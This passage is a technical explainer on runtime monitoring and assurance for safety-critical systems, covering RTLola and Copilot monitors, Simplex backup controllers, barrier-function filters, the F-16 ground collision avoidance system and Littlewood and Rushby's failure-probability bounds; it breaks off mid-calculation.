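Such approximations can miss violations. One of Schwenger's rules is that a barometer must provide between 9 and 11 readings in every second. RTLola counts the readings once per second. For example, 3 readings might arrive in the first half of one second and 7 in the second half, followed by 7 and then 3 in the halves of the next second. The monitor would count 10 each time, although 14 readings arrived in the one-second period between the two midpoints.

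Researchers have used the RTLola language to monitor unmanned aircraft and car emissions, according to *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026). That paper extends RTLola so that a monitor can create new streams while running, with checks beforehand to rule out some errors. A monitor could then track a changing number of nearby aircraft.

Baumeister and colleagues also extended RTLola in 2026 so that rules can refer to future values. The monitor waits for the value, then reports when the problem began. At the longest delay tested, such a rule took 13.5% longer to run than an equivalent rule about the past. The extended version also accepts some rules with no fixed memory limit, such as the one about takeoffs and altitude. In tests on three drone flights, memory use stayed low because the monitor cleared its memory whenever the drone took off or reached the altitude, but low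 memory use is not guaranteed.

Their second extension predicts future values from recent ones, which could give a system more time to respond. In ten simulated drone flights, the monitor fitted a straight line to the last five values. It predicted 94.7% of geofence violations 0.25 seconds ahead, with false alarms in 0.7% of the cases where no violation followed. For altitude violations, the figures were 88% and 1.4%. Predictions further ahead were less accurate. Even a small false alarm rate can be a problem when a monitor makes several predictions every second, so a prediction may be better suited to triggering an early warning than an emergency stop.

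### Noisy and missing observations

A correct monitor can still reach the wrong verdict if its observations are wrong. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) describes four ways a trace can change between the system and the monitor. An observation can disappear, appear twice, change content or swap places with the next one. Messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and lost data from drones have caused false readings that forced engineers to adjust monitors by hand.

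The effect of lost, repeated, reordered or corrupted observations depends on the property being monitored. If the rule is that a drone must never leave its geofence, a lost observation can make the monitor miss a violation but cannot make it raise a false alarm. Repeated or reordered observations do not affect whether the monitor detects a violation of this rule, but a corrupted observation can cause either a missed violation or a false alarm.

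The rule about returning within two seconds is more fragile. Suppose the monitor loses the observation at time 3 of the flight in the table, when the drone was inside. If the monitor measures time by counting observations, it records the drone outside three times in a row and raises a false alarm at time 4. Timestamping each observation would reveal the gap, but not where the drone was at time 3. Ferguson and colleagues offer a logic for working out which properties survive which disturbances, so that engineers can address this before they build the monitor.

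Engineers often reduce noise by averaging readings. Copilot's thermostat averages five temperature readings, and Baumeister and colleagues average a drone's altitude over two seconds. Averaging causes a delay, just as a confirmation time does. If the temperature suddenly drops from 20°C to 17°C, the five-reading average falls below 18°C only at the fourth new reading. This delay hardly matters for heating a room, but engineers would have to allow for such a delay in a vehicle's trigger distance.

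A monitor can also miss a brief event. Goodloe, in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, explains that Copilot reads the system's data at intervals instead of adding code to the system to report every change. This interferes less with the system, but a value may change and change back between two readings. The Copilot team analyses the computer's schedule and runs experiments to choose a high enough sampling rate. Goodloe reports that this works well on operating systems with predictable timing, but that the team cannot give strong assurances on others.

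Averaging and faster readings do not help if a sensor is persistently wrong. In an earlier study that included flight tests, Goodloe's group used several sensors, and Copilot monitors compared their values and took a majority vote. The system could tolerate one faulty component, even one that sent different values to different computers.

### Conditions that no sensor can measure directly

Sometimes the data needed to check a property are not available. Goodloe says that this is often a significant obstacle and has sometimes stopped progress. The hardware may be closed or proprietary, or the data may exist in a form the monitor cannot use. Engineers can add a sensor, change the format of the data or rewrite the property in terms of something observable. A rewritten property may no longer match the hazard. "Do not hit a pedestrian" might become "keep five metres from any object in the vehicle's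 path", but Goodloe asks whether that is what the safety expert wanted.

A future collision between aircraft is another condition that no sensor can measure, but a monitor can calculate whether one is likely. Scott and colleagues wrote a Copilot monitor for this, based on an existing method for keeping unmanned aircraft at a safe distance from others. It uses the relative horizontal position **s** and relative horizontal velocity **v** of the two aircraft. If both keep their present course and speed, the time until they are closest is:

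*t* = −(**s** · **v**)/(**v** · **v**)

Suppose another aircraft is 4,000 metres ahead and 300 metres to one side, and the gap ahead is closing at 100 m/s. Then **s** · **v** is −400,000 and **v** · **v** is 10,000, so the aircraft will be closest in 40 seconds, when they will be 300 metres apart. With limits of 500 metres and 45 seconds, the monitor counts this as a horizontal violation even though the aircraft are still 4 kilometres apart. It raises an alarm only if they are also too close in altitude or soon will be.

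CopilotVerifier proved in less than a second that the generated C program raises this alarm in the same cases as the original specification. The proof does not cover the accuracy of the positions or the assumption that both aircraft will keep their course and speed.

Those positions often come from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own location. The broadcasts can be wrong, and an attacker can fake them. Torens and colleagues describe an RTLola monitor that compares each broadcast with a measurement from the drone's own active sensor. The aviation standard they follow requires the two to agree within a quarter of a nautical mile (about 460 metres) in distance and 200 feet in altitude. An automatic system may manoeuvre only in response to aircraft whose broadcasts pass this check.

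The drone must repeat this comparison every ten seconds. At 600 knots, the highest closing speed the standard assumes, two aircraft come about three kilometres closer in that time. Engineers have to add this interval to the monitor's other delays when they set the distance at which the drone starts avoiding another aircraft.

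## How can a system mask a hazard once it is detected?

When a monitor detects a hazardous condition in time, something still has to act on its alarm. Engineers often call the result masking, but that word can refer to three different outcomes:

- **The service continues correctly.** If an aircraft has three sensors and one gives a wrong reading, a majority vote can discard it, and the pilots notice no change.
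- **The service continues in a reduced form.** Some heart pacemakers, as Littlewood and Rushby mention, have a simple hardware "safety core" that backs up a more complex main system.
- **The service stops safely.** At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, two protection systems watch the reactor, and either can shut it down.

Developers have to state which outcome their safety case relies on. Shutdown supports the claim that a reactor will not overheat, but not the claim that a pacemaker will keep a patient's heart beating.

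### Making up for a lost function

A monitor alone cannot keep a service running. Littlewood and Rushby point out that it only turns a malfunction into a loss of function. If the other systems ignore an autopilot that steers wrongly, the aircraft receives no commands until a second autopilot or the pilots take over.

Littlewood and Rushby describe an incident in which nothing compensated in time for a failure to transfer fuel. On February 8, 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that supplied them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the transfer of fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to control the pumps. Both had known faults, and the one judged healthier could not transmit its commands.

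A separate component monitored the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the computer that alerted the pilots discarded that warning unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew found the empty tanks only after the engines stopped, and landed in Amsterdam. The aircraft's spare computer and independent monitor did not help because the rule for deciding which computer was healthy was wrong. The investigators recommended letting the separate component trigger the low-fuel warning at any time.

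### The possible responses

One response is to **replace a bad value**. The A330's flight control computers did this when they used a stored angle of attack for 1.2 seconds. Stored values soon go out of date. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, its stored position would be wrong by 20 metres after one second. A reading from another working sensor avoids this problem and can let the service continue correctly.

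The monitor can also **block or modify a command**. The new monitor on the 737 MAX blocks a faulty computer's commands to the stabiliser. Blocking is suitable only if the system can do without the command for a while. A car on a bend cannot do without steering, so its monitor might instead limit how sharply the wheels turn.

A third option is to **restart a component or roll it back**. A restart clears errors from the component's memory, but the component is unavailable until it finishes restarting. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, an automatic reset of a data bus blanked the instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A rollback returns a program to a state saved before the error. It can undo a calculation but not a physical action, such as a robot dropping a box. Neither method removes a design fault, so the same inputs may cause the same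 error again.

The system can **switch to a backup controller**. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an unmanned aircraft does this when its guidance system overrides the machine-learned controller. The backup usually does less than the main controller, so it may keep the aircraft inside its airspace without completing the mission.

A system can also **hand over to redundant equipment or a person**. For the A340, Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, because a wrong distribution could trigger an alarm early in the flight. The system would probably warn the pilots, who would follow their standard procedures. This works if the pilots have time to understand the warning and can act on it.

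Finally, the system can **move to a safe state**. The Therac-25's added circuit did this by stopping the beam. A system can also be in a safe state while moving. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of an airplane flying in a safe circle and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. The airplane can circle safely only while its fuel lasts, so circling gives the system time for another response.

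### Backup controllers and the recoverable set

Researchers have developed the theory of backup controllers in particular detail. The basic design is the Simplex architecture, which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace to work by Seto in 1998 and Sha in 2001. The broader term "runtime assurance" also covers systems that adjust the main controller's commands.

A Simplex system has a main controller, a backup controller, a monitor and a switch. The main controller may be a person, a neural network or any software too complex to verify fully. If the other three parts work, the system stays safe whatever the main controller does. Engineers can therefore change the main controller without repeating the proof of safety.

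The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no braking system could stop it in time. Engineers therefore have to distinguish between two sets of states:

- The **constraint set** contains every state that satisfies the safety rule at that moment. For the car, this is every state in which it has not hit the wall.
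- The **recoverable set**, which Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set, contains only states from which the backup controller can keep the system within the constraint set forever.

Let *C* be the constraint set and *S* the recoverable set, which lies within *C*. If the system is in *S* when the backup takes over, it stays in *S* from then on.

The vehicle from the calculation of trigger distances can illustrate this. It travels at up to 2 metres per second (m/s), and its brakes slow it at 4 m/s². If *d* is its distance from an obstacle, *v* its speed and *a* its deceleration, it is in the recoverable set when:

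*d* ≥ *v*²/2*a*

At 2 m/s, it needs at least 0.5 metres. For simplicity, this ignores delays in the monitor and the brakes.

### The switching rule

At each time step, the monitor applies the following rule:

1. Predict the state that the main controller's command would produce by the next step.
2. If that state is in the recoverable set, let the command through.
3. Otherwise, use the backup controller's command.

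A system that starts in the recoverable set then never leaves it, because the monitor lets a command through only if the next state is recoverable, and the backup's command always leads from one recoverable state to another.

The table shows the rule with a time step of 0.1 seconds. The main controller commands the vehicle to continue at 2 m/s, or 0.2 metres per step.

| Distance now | Predicted distance | Distance needed to stop | Choice |
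|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.8 m | 0.5 m | Let the command through |
| 0.8 m | 0.6 m | 0.5 m | Let the command through |
| 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 0.5 m | Brake |

The backup starts braking 0.6 metres from the obstacle and stops the vehicle 0.1 metres from it. If the monitor checked only the current state, it would accept 0.6 metres as sufficient and let the vehicle continue. At the next step the vehicle would be 0.4 metres away and, even with full braking, would hit the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s.

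The switch must therefore happen while the vehicle is still in the recoverable set. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) similarly point out in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* that by the time a runtime verification monitor detects that a physical system is about to violate a property, the violation may already be unavoidable.

Engineers often add a buffer by switching to the backup at the edge of a smaller set of states inside the recoverable set. This leaves the backup room to recover if a gust or a wet floor pushes the system slightly further than the model predicted.

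### Finding the recoverable set

One formula describes the recoverable set for a vehicle in front of a wall, but engineers may be unable to calculate the set for a complex system with many variables, or may find only a small part of it. If they use that small part, the system is safe but the backup takes over more often than it needs to.

The alternative is to simulate the backup while the system is running. Before passing on a command, the monitor predicts what would happen if the backup took over at the next step. The predicted path must satisfy the safety rule throughout and end in a state that engineers already know to be safe, such as a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated spacecraft that must stay at least half a kilometre from another. Each backup plan ends in a natural orbit that keeps clear of the other spacecraft without thrust.

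With this method, engineers do not have to prove that the backup controller always finds a safe plan. If it fails to find one, the system follows the last plan that passed the check. Even a neural network can therefore propose the plans, provided that a reliable monitor checks them.

Abate and colleagues extend the idea to the main controller. They start with a "high assurance region", in which the backup can keep the system safe. The main controller may leave the region if it first provides a series of commands that would bring the system back. The monitor simulates those commands, and the system stores them. If the main controller later fails to provide a new way back, the system carries out the stored commands and permanently gives control to the backup. This lets the system do more than the backup could do safely on its own, but the monitor has to run many simulations at every step.

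All these guarantees depend on the model used for the predictions. A simulation also checks only a finite number of moments, so the system could briefly break the rule between them. Longer predictions are also more sensitive to noise. One remedy is to predict a range of possible states instead of a single path, and to switch if any of them is unsafe. This strengthens the guarantee but causes earlier switches.

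### Returning control and combining backups

Engineers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, a faulty main controller may immediately recreate the danger. The system can then switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out equipment. Many designs therefore keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person checking the system.

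A system with several backups needs a rule for choosing between them. For example, an aircraft might be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. Its separate parts are easier to verify, but the aircraft might cross the airspace boundary while avoiding the ground. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that integration greatly increases cost and development time.

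### Continuous correction with a barrier function

A Simplex switch replaces the main controller's command completely. A control barrier function allows the system to change the command only as much as necessary. It applies to systems whose behaviour engineers can write as:

rate of change of *x* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

Here *x* is the state of the system and *u* is the command. The function *f* describes how the state changes without a command, and *g* describes the effect of the command.

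Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the recoverable set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Every command must then satisfy this inequality:

∇*h*(*x*)·*f*(*x*) + ∇*h*(*x*)·*g*(*x*)*u* + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇*h*(*x*) describes how *h* changes with each part of the state. The first two terms add up to the rate at which *h* is changing. The function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0.

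The inequality prevents *h* from falling faster than α(*h*). Far inside the set, α(*h*) is large, so the system can approach the edge quickly. At the edge, α(*h*) is zero, so *h* cannot fall further and the system cannot leave the set. If the main controller issues a command that violates the inequality, a filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

For the vehicle, engineers can use *h* = 2*ad* − *v*², which is 8*d* − *v*². If *u* is the vehicle's acceleration, *h* changes at a rate of −8*v* − 2*vu*. With α(*h*) = 2*h*, the inequality becomes:

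−8*v* − 2*vu* + 2(8*d* − *v*²) ≥ 0

The table compares the filter with the hard switch. Each row assumes the vehicle is travelling at 2 m/s and the main controller commands it to maintain that speed.

| Distance | Filter | Hard switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | No braking | No braking |
| 1.0 m | Brake at 2 m/s² | No braking |
| 0.75 m | Brake at 3 m/s² | No braking |
| 0.5 m | Brake at 4 m/s² | Brake at 4 m/s² |

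The choice of α determines how gradually the filter corrects. With α(*h*) = 8*h*, the filter would not brake until the vehicle was 0.75 metres away, and would then brake more sharply.

The rate of change of *h* must depend on the command; otherwise the filter cannot use the inequality to tell good commands from bad ones. The distance *d* would not work as *h*, because its rate of change is −*v*, which does not contain the command. Engineers must also make sure that some available command always satisfies the inequality. In this example full braking always does, because its effect on *h* exactly cancels the effect of the vehicle's movement.

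The filter avoids abrupt interventions, which matters in a passenger car. But it needs more computation than a simple switch, and engineers usually have to find a suitable *h* first. A hard switch with one fixed manoeuvre can run on older computers and is easier for people to understand. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trust a familiar manoeuvre more.

### Safe outputs and unchanged behaviour

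Enforcement theory, a branch of computer science, studies what a monitor can achieve by changing a system's behaviour. It has two main requirements:

- **Soundness:** every output satisfies the safety property.
- **Transparency:** if the system's behaviour already satisfies the property, the monitor leaves it unchanged.

Each requirement is easy to meet alone, since a monitor that does nothing is perfectly transparent. The difficulty is to meet both.

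In 2000, Schneider studied monitors that stop a program before it violates a property. Later researchers studied edit automata, which can change a sequence of actions before passing it on. Abate and colleagues point out that more than one edit automaton can enforce a given property, and that it is unclear how hard they are to construct. They also note that an edit automaton works on software commands, but a physical system may already be moving too fast for any edit to help.

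The two requirements can conflict when a monitor cannot observe everything it needs. Suppose a train's doors must never open while it is moving, and the monitor's speed sensor reads zero at any speed below 3 kilometres per hour. If the driver presses the button to open the doors while the sensor reads zero, the train may have stopped or may still be rolling slowly. The monitor has the same information in both cases, so it must respond in the same way. It may violate the safety rule if it lets the doors open, or block a correct command if it keeps them closed.

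No monitor with only that information can meet both requirements. The engineers could add a more sensitive sensor. If the train always comes to rest within four seconds of the first zero reading, they could instead make the monitor wait that long. The doors would then open only when the train had stopped, but passengers would sometimes wait unnecessarily. The delay is probably acceptable on a train, although it still breaks the strict form of transparency.

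Practical methods are often not fully transparent. For permissiveness, for example, SMOF requires only that a robot can still reach the states it needs, so the monitor may interrupt safe behaviour. The barrier filter also changes some safe commands. At a distance of one metre, the vehicle could continue at full speed for another step and still stop in time, but the filter already makes it brake.

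How engineers balance the two requirements depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Hobbs and colleagues contrast elevator doors with fighter aircraft. An elevator should almost never fail to detect a person in the doorway, even if its doors sometimes reopen for no reason. In a fighter, an unnecessary intervention can ruin a mission.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The main evidence from operational use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. It guards against crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness or becoming disoriented. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities.

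Auto GCAS is a Simplex system in which the pilot is the main controller. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre started immediately, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

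The collision avoidance system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. To avoid doing harm, the system must not act during aerial refuelling or when equipment it depends on has failed. To avoid interfering, it must not act during landings, and pilots can turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, leaving them without its protection.

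To find out how long the system could wait before acting, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided not to count an intervention as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when recovery is possible. Pilots who need to fly very low can select a mode with smaller safety margins, which gives less protection.

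In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned the pilot, and his instructor told him three times over the radio to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled it level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A monitor that only gave warnings would have failed here because the pilot was unconscious.

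The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its page *Auto GCAS*. The head of the company's Israeli branch repeated Lockheed Martin's figures in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The article also reported that Israel's air force would install the system on its F-16s.

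These counts are strong evidence that the system has prevented deaths, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance of recovering unaided. They do not show how often it failed to prevent a crash or acted unnecessarily. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of the crashes it is designed for, but that figure describes the system's capability and is not a count from service.

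Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. If the tests represented real use, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560 pull-ups, at 95% confidence.

Auto GCAS is also relevant to Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal because engineers added it to an aircraft already in service, as a software update, in response to a known hazard. However, its development drew on nearly three decades of research, and Lockheed Martin describes its algorithms as complex, so it is not the very simple monitor that Littlewood and Rushby have in mind.

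Ground collision is also unusually well suited to this approach because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and one manoeuvre works in most situations. The system handles an incapacitated or distracted pilot, but it depends on a working aircraft. If a design flaw disabled the flight controls, the backup could not pull up.

The system has been available on the F-35 since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will also begin fitting it to some of its jets. Other aircraft may need different manoeuvres, because many cannot pull up as sharply as a fighter. Versions designed for small drones and cargo aircraft check three or more possible escapes and act only when one is left.

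### The ASTM standard

ASTM International, a standards organisation, has turned the backup-controller design into an aircraft standard, F3269. The first version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. It offered guidance on the evidence a developer could give an aviation authority to show that a complex function would stay within safe limits.

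The current version, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to aircraft systems more generally. It covers complex functions that developers have not built to traditional aerospace standards, including commercial products. If one of these functions is about to take the aircraft outside its limits, a safety monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. The design can include several recovery functions for different dangers. Hobbs and colleagues write that the revision also makes it possible to use filters that adjust commands instead of switching controllers.

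ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", in which developers show before deployment that the complex function itself is safe. With runtime assurance, much of that work shifts to the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which should be simpler to verify. But Hobbs and colleagues still consider some confidence in the main controller necessary. If the backup constantly has to take over, the monitor and the backup have more opportunities to fail, and the aircraft has little time to carry out its task.

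## How much can a monitor lower the risk?

A monitor lowers risk only to the extent that it acts when the system reaches a hazardous condition. If a system and its monitor each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, multiplying the two probabilities gives one dangerous failure in a million uses. Experiments with software show that engineers cannot assume the failures are independent.

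### Why multiplying the probabilities is wrong

In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written independently for the same task. Six never failed, according to *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017). The others tended to fail on the same inputs, so pairs of them failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

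Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation a year earlier: some inputs are harder than others for any programmer to handle correctly. Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, that each of two programs independently fails on one difficult input in ten, and that neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or one input in 1,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates predicts.

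The general formula is:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

The covariance measures the extent to which the same cases are hard for both programs. In the example it is 0.000099, which is almost all of the result. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives the same formula for AI agents that back each other up. It adds that dependence has the opposite effect on a chain in which every part must work, because multiplying the parts' success probabilities then overestimates the chance that the chain fails.

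Engineers rarely know the covariance, so one proposal is to test whether the channels fail independently before multiplying their failure probabilities. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) proposes this for driverless freight trains that look for obstacles with two channels, one of them a neural network. Such tests can support modest reliability claims, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible test can validate independence for very strong ones. If each channel fails once in 10,000 demands, independent channels would fail together once in 100 million, and testers would need several hundred million demands to check that figure.

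Another response is to use pessimistic figures for both channels and hope this makes up for any dependence between them. Zhao and colleagues object that nobody knows how to weigh the pessimism against the dependence. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* tries to make this reasoning rigorous by asking assessors how confident they are that the channels are "not worse than independence".

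A second channel can still be useful. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the benefit in Knight and Leveson's experiment was considerable on average. However, the benefit for one particular system is hard to work out.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for systems in which one channel is very simple. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. The software in the station's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, because it tests the system's hardware and manages its spare parts as well as shutting down the reactor. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults. The system was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the reactor must shut down.

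The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software. Its designers might plausibly have claimed that it had no design faults. A regulator would not accept that claim as certain, but might accept it as very probable.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe the simple channel by its probability of imperfection, which is the probability that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail critically. A channel may depart from some detailed requirement and still be perfect if it never fails critically, while a channel that exactly matches a mistaken specification may be imperfect. The definition leaves out hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better and can account for separately.

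Let *pA* be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let *pB* be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. Either channel can shut down the reactor, so there are four cases:

| Channel A on this demand | Channel B | Does the system fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Perfect | No |
| Works | Imperfect | No |
| Fails | Perfect | No |
| Fails | Imperfect | Possibly |

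The bound follows in four steps:

1. The system can fail only in the last case.
2. An imperfect B might still work on this demand. To be cautious, assume that it always fails when A does. The probability of system failure is then at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. By the definition of conditional probability, this equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × *pB*.
4. Whether B is imperfect makes no difference to whether A fails on this demand, so the first factor is simply *pA*.

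The result is:

P(system fails) ≤ *pA* × *pB*

Only the fourth step is invalid for two ordinary failure probabilities. If A fails, the demand was probably a difficult one, which makes B more likely to fail on it too. But whether B is perfect does not depend on the demand. Zhao and colleagues compare this to two independent draws, one from an urn containing all the demands that A might face and the other from an urn containing all the programs that B's developers might have written.

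In the example with difficult inputs, suppose B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The bound is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one failure in 100,000, even if an imperfect B would fail on exactly the same inputs as A.

Under this method, B's high reliability doesn't lower the bound unless B might be perfect. If B is known to fail once in a million demands, it is certainly imperfect, so *pB* is 1 and the bound is no better than for A alone.

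### Mistakes common to both channels

Assessors do not know the true values of *pA* and *pB*. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a short account of the method, concludes that assessors' beliefs about the two channels are probably not independent. If A fails in testing, for example, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, and so lose confidence in B as well.

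The effect can be significant. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements (*pA* = 10⁻⁴ and *pB* = 10⁻³) or misunderstood them (*pA* = 10⁻² and *pB* = 10⁻¹). Multiplying the average of *pA* by the average of *pB* gives about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. The correct figure, the average of the two products, is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, about twice as high.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* that some common fault affects both channels. They assume the worst about such a fault, namely that it makes the system fail on every demand. If *PA* and *PB* are the assessors' average estimates in the absence of a common fault, the bound becomes:

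P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *PA* × *PB*

They illustrate it with these values:

- ***C* = 10⁻⁵.** They think that a value as low as 10⁻⁷ is plausible for common faults alone. They use the higher figure, which is also the recommended limit for such claims in the British nuclear industry, so that it covers any link between the assessors' beliefs.
- ***PA* = 10⁻³.** Random testing can support values down to about 10⁻⁴, provided that the tests have the same mix of demands as real operation.
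- ***PB* = 10⁻².** They chose a cautious value because nobody had experience of assessing this probability.

The result is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. Littlewood and Rushby describe the figures as comparable to those used for real systems, but this is an illustration, not the official assessment of Sizewell B. Zhao and colleagues suppose a reactor makes two demands a year for 50 years. At 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, the chance of at least one failure in that time would be about 0.2%.

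Improving B soon stops helping much. With a *PB* of 10⁻³, the result falls only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Even if *PA* and *PB* were both 10⁻⁴, the total would still be about 10⁻⁵, because it can't fall below *C*. Littlewood and Rushby advise scepticism about claims of extremely low failure probabilities, especially those that depend on a very small *C*.

### The formulas for a monitored system

A monitored system differs from a reactor's protection system in two ways. The operational channel works continuously, so engineers measure its failures per hour instead of per demand. And only the monitor can raise an alarm, so every false intervention comes from it.

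For missed hazards, Littlewood and Rushby obtain this bound:

missed hazards per hour ≤ *M1* + *FA* × *PB1*

*FA* is the rate at which the operational channel violates a safety property. *PB1* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting such violations. *M1* is the rate of missed hazards caused by anything the channel and monitor share, such as a sensor.

Suppose that *FA* is 10⁻⁵ per hour, *PB1* is 10⁻³ and *M1* is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The bound is 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The monitor has reduced the rate of dangerous failures by a factor of 500. The table shows what happens when one value changes.

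| Change | *FA* | *PB1* | *M1* | Missed hazards per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A less reliable shared sensor | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | About 10⁻⁶ |

With the less reliable sensor, the monitor reduces the rate by a factor of only ten. A separate sensor would improve that, but more work on the monitor's software would not.

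Littlewood and Rushby consider *M1* easier to reduce than *C* because *M1* covers only shared equipment. They argue that the monitor is unlikely to repeat the operational channel's mistakes, since it checks properties taken from the safety case rather than from the detailed software requirements. This argument is reasonable for mistakes in the software requirements, but if the safety case omits a hazard, the monitor will not check for it.

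Aviation guidelines already suggest that a system needing Level A assurance, the highest level, can use an operational channel assured only to Level C if its monitor is assured to Level A. Littlewood and Rushby see their formulas as a mathematical basis for such rules.

The bound for false interventions has the same form:

false interventions per hour ≤ *M2* + *FB2* × *PB2*

*PB2* is the probability that the monitor contains a fault that could cause a false intervention, and *FB2* is how often it would intervene falsely if it had such a fault. *M2* is the rate of false interventions due to shared equipment. Testing without a false alarm might support an *FB2* of about 10⁻³ per hour. If *PB2* is also 10⁻³ and *M2* is 10⁻⁸ per hour, the monitor would intervene falsely about once in a million hours.

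That figure covers only faults in the monitor. It leaves out false alarms from a monitor that works as designed. Severe gusts caused such alarms in Hübener and colleagues' simulations.

To find the total risk, engineers multiply each rate by the cost of the event:

risk per hour ≤ *c1* × (*M1* + *FA* × *PB1*) + *c2* × (*M2* + *FB2* × *PB2*)

Here *c1* is the cost of a missed hazard and *c2* the cost of a false intervention. Suppose a missed hazard costs 1,000 units. Without a monitor, the risk in the first example is 1,000 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.01 units per hour. The monitor's effect depends heavily on *c2*:

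| Cost of a false intervention | Risk from missed hazards | Risk from false interventions | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.00002 | 0.000001 | 0.000021 |
| 1,000 units | 0.00002 | 0.00101 | 0.00103 |

A false intervention might do one unit of harm if it only shows the pilots a warning, but as much harm as a missed hazard if it takes away something they urgently need, such as their instrument displays. In the second case, false interventions make up 98% of the remaining risk, although the total is still about a tenth of what it was without the monitor.

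The second half of the formula does not contain *FA*, because a monitor can intervene falsely in any hour of operation, however rarely the system fails. If the operational channel failed once in a billion hours, the risk without a monitor would be 0.000001 units per hour. If each false intervention counted as 1,000 units, adding this monitor would make the risk about 1,000 times higher.

### A worked example for a known flaw

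Littlewood and Rushby consider a monitor that guards against undiscovered faults, to protect people if the safety case is wrong. They note that such a monitor is redundant if the safety case is sound, because the operational channel then already satisfies the properties that the monitor checks.

The monitor that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest in their footnote has a different job, because a defeater has already shown that the system is flawed. Suppose, as a worked example, that the flaw produces a hazardous condition once in 100 hours. *FA* is then 10⁻² per hour. With the same monitor as before, the bound is:

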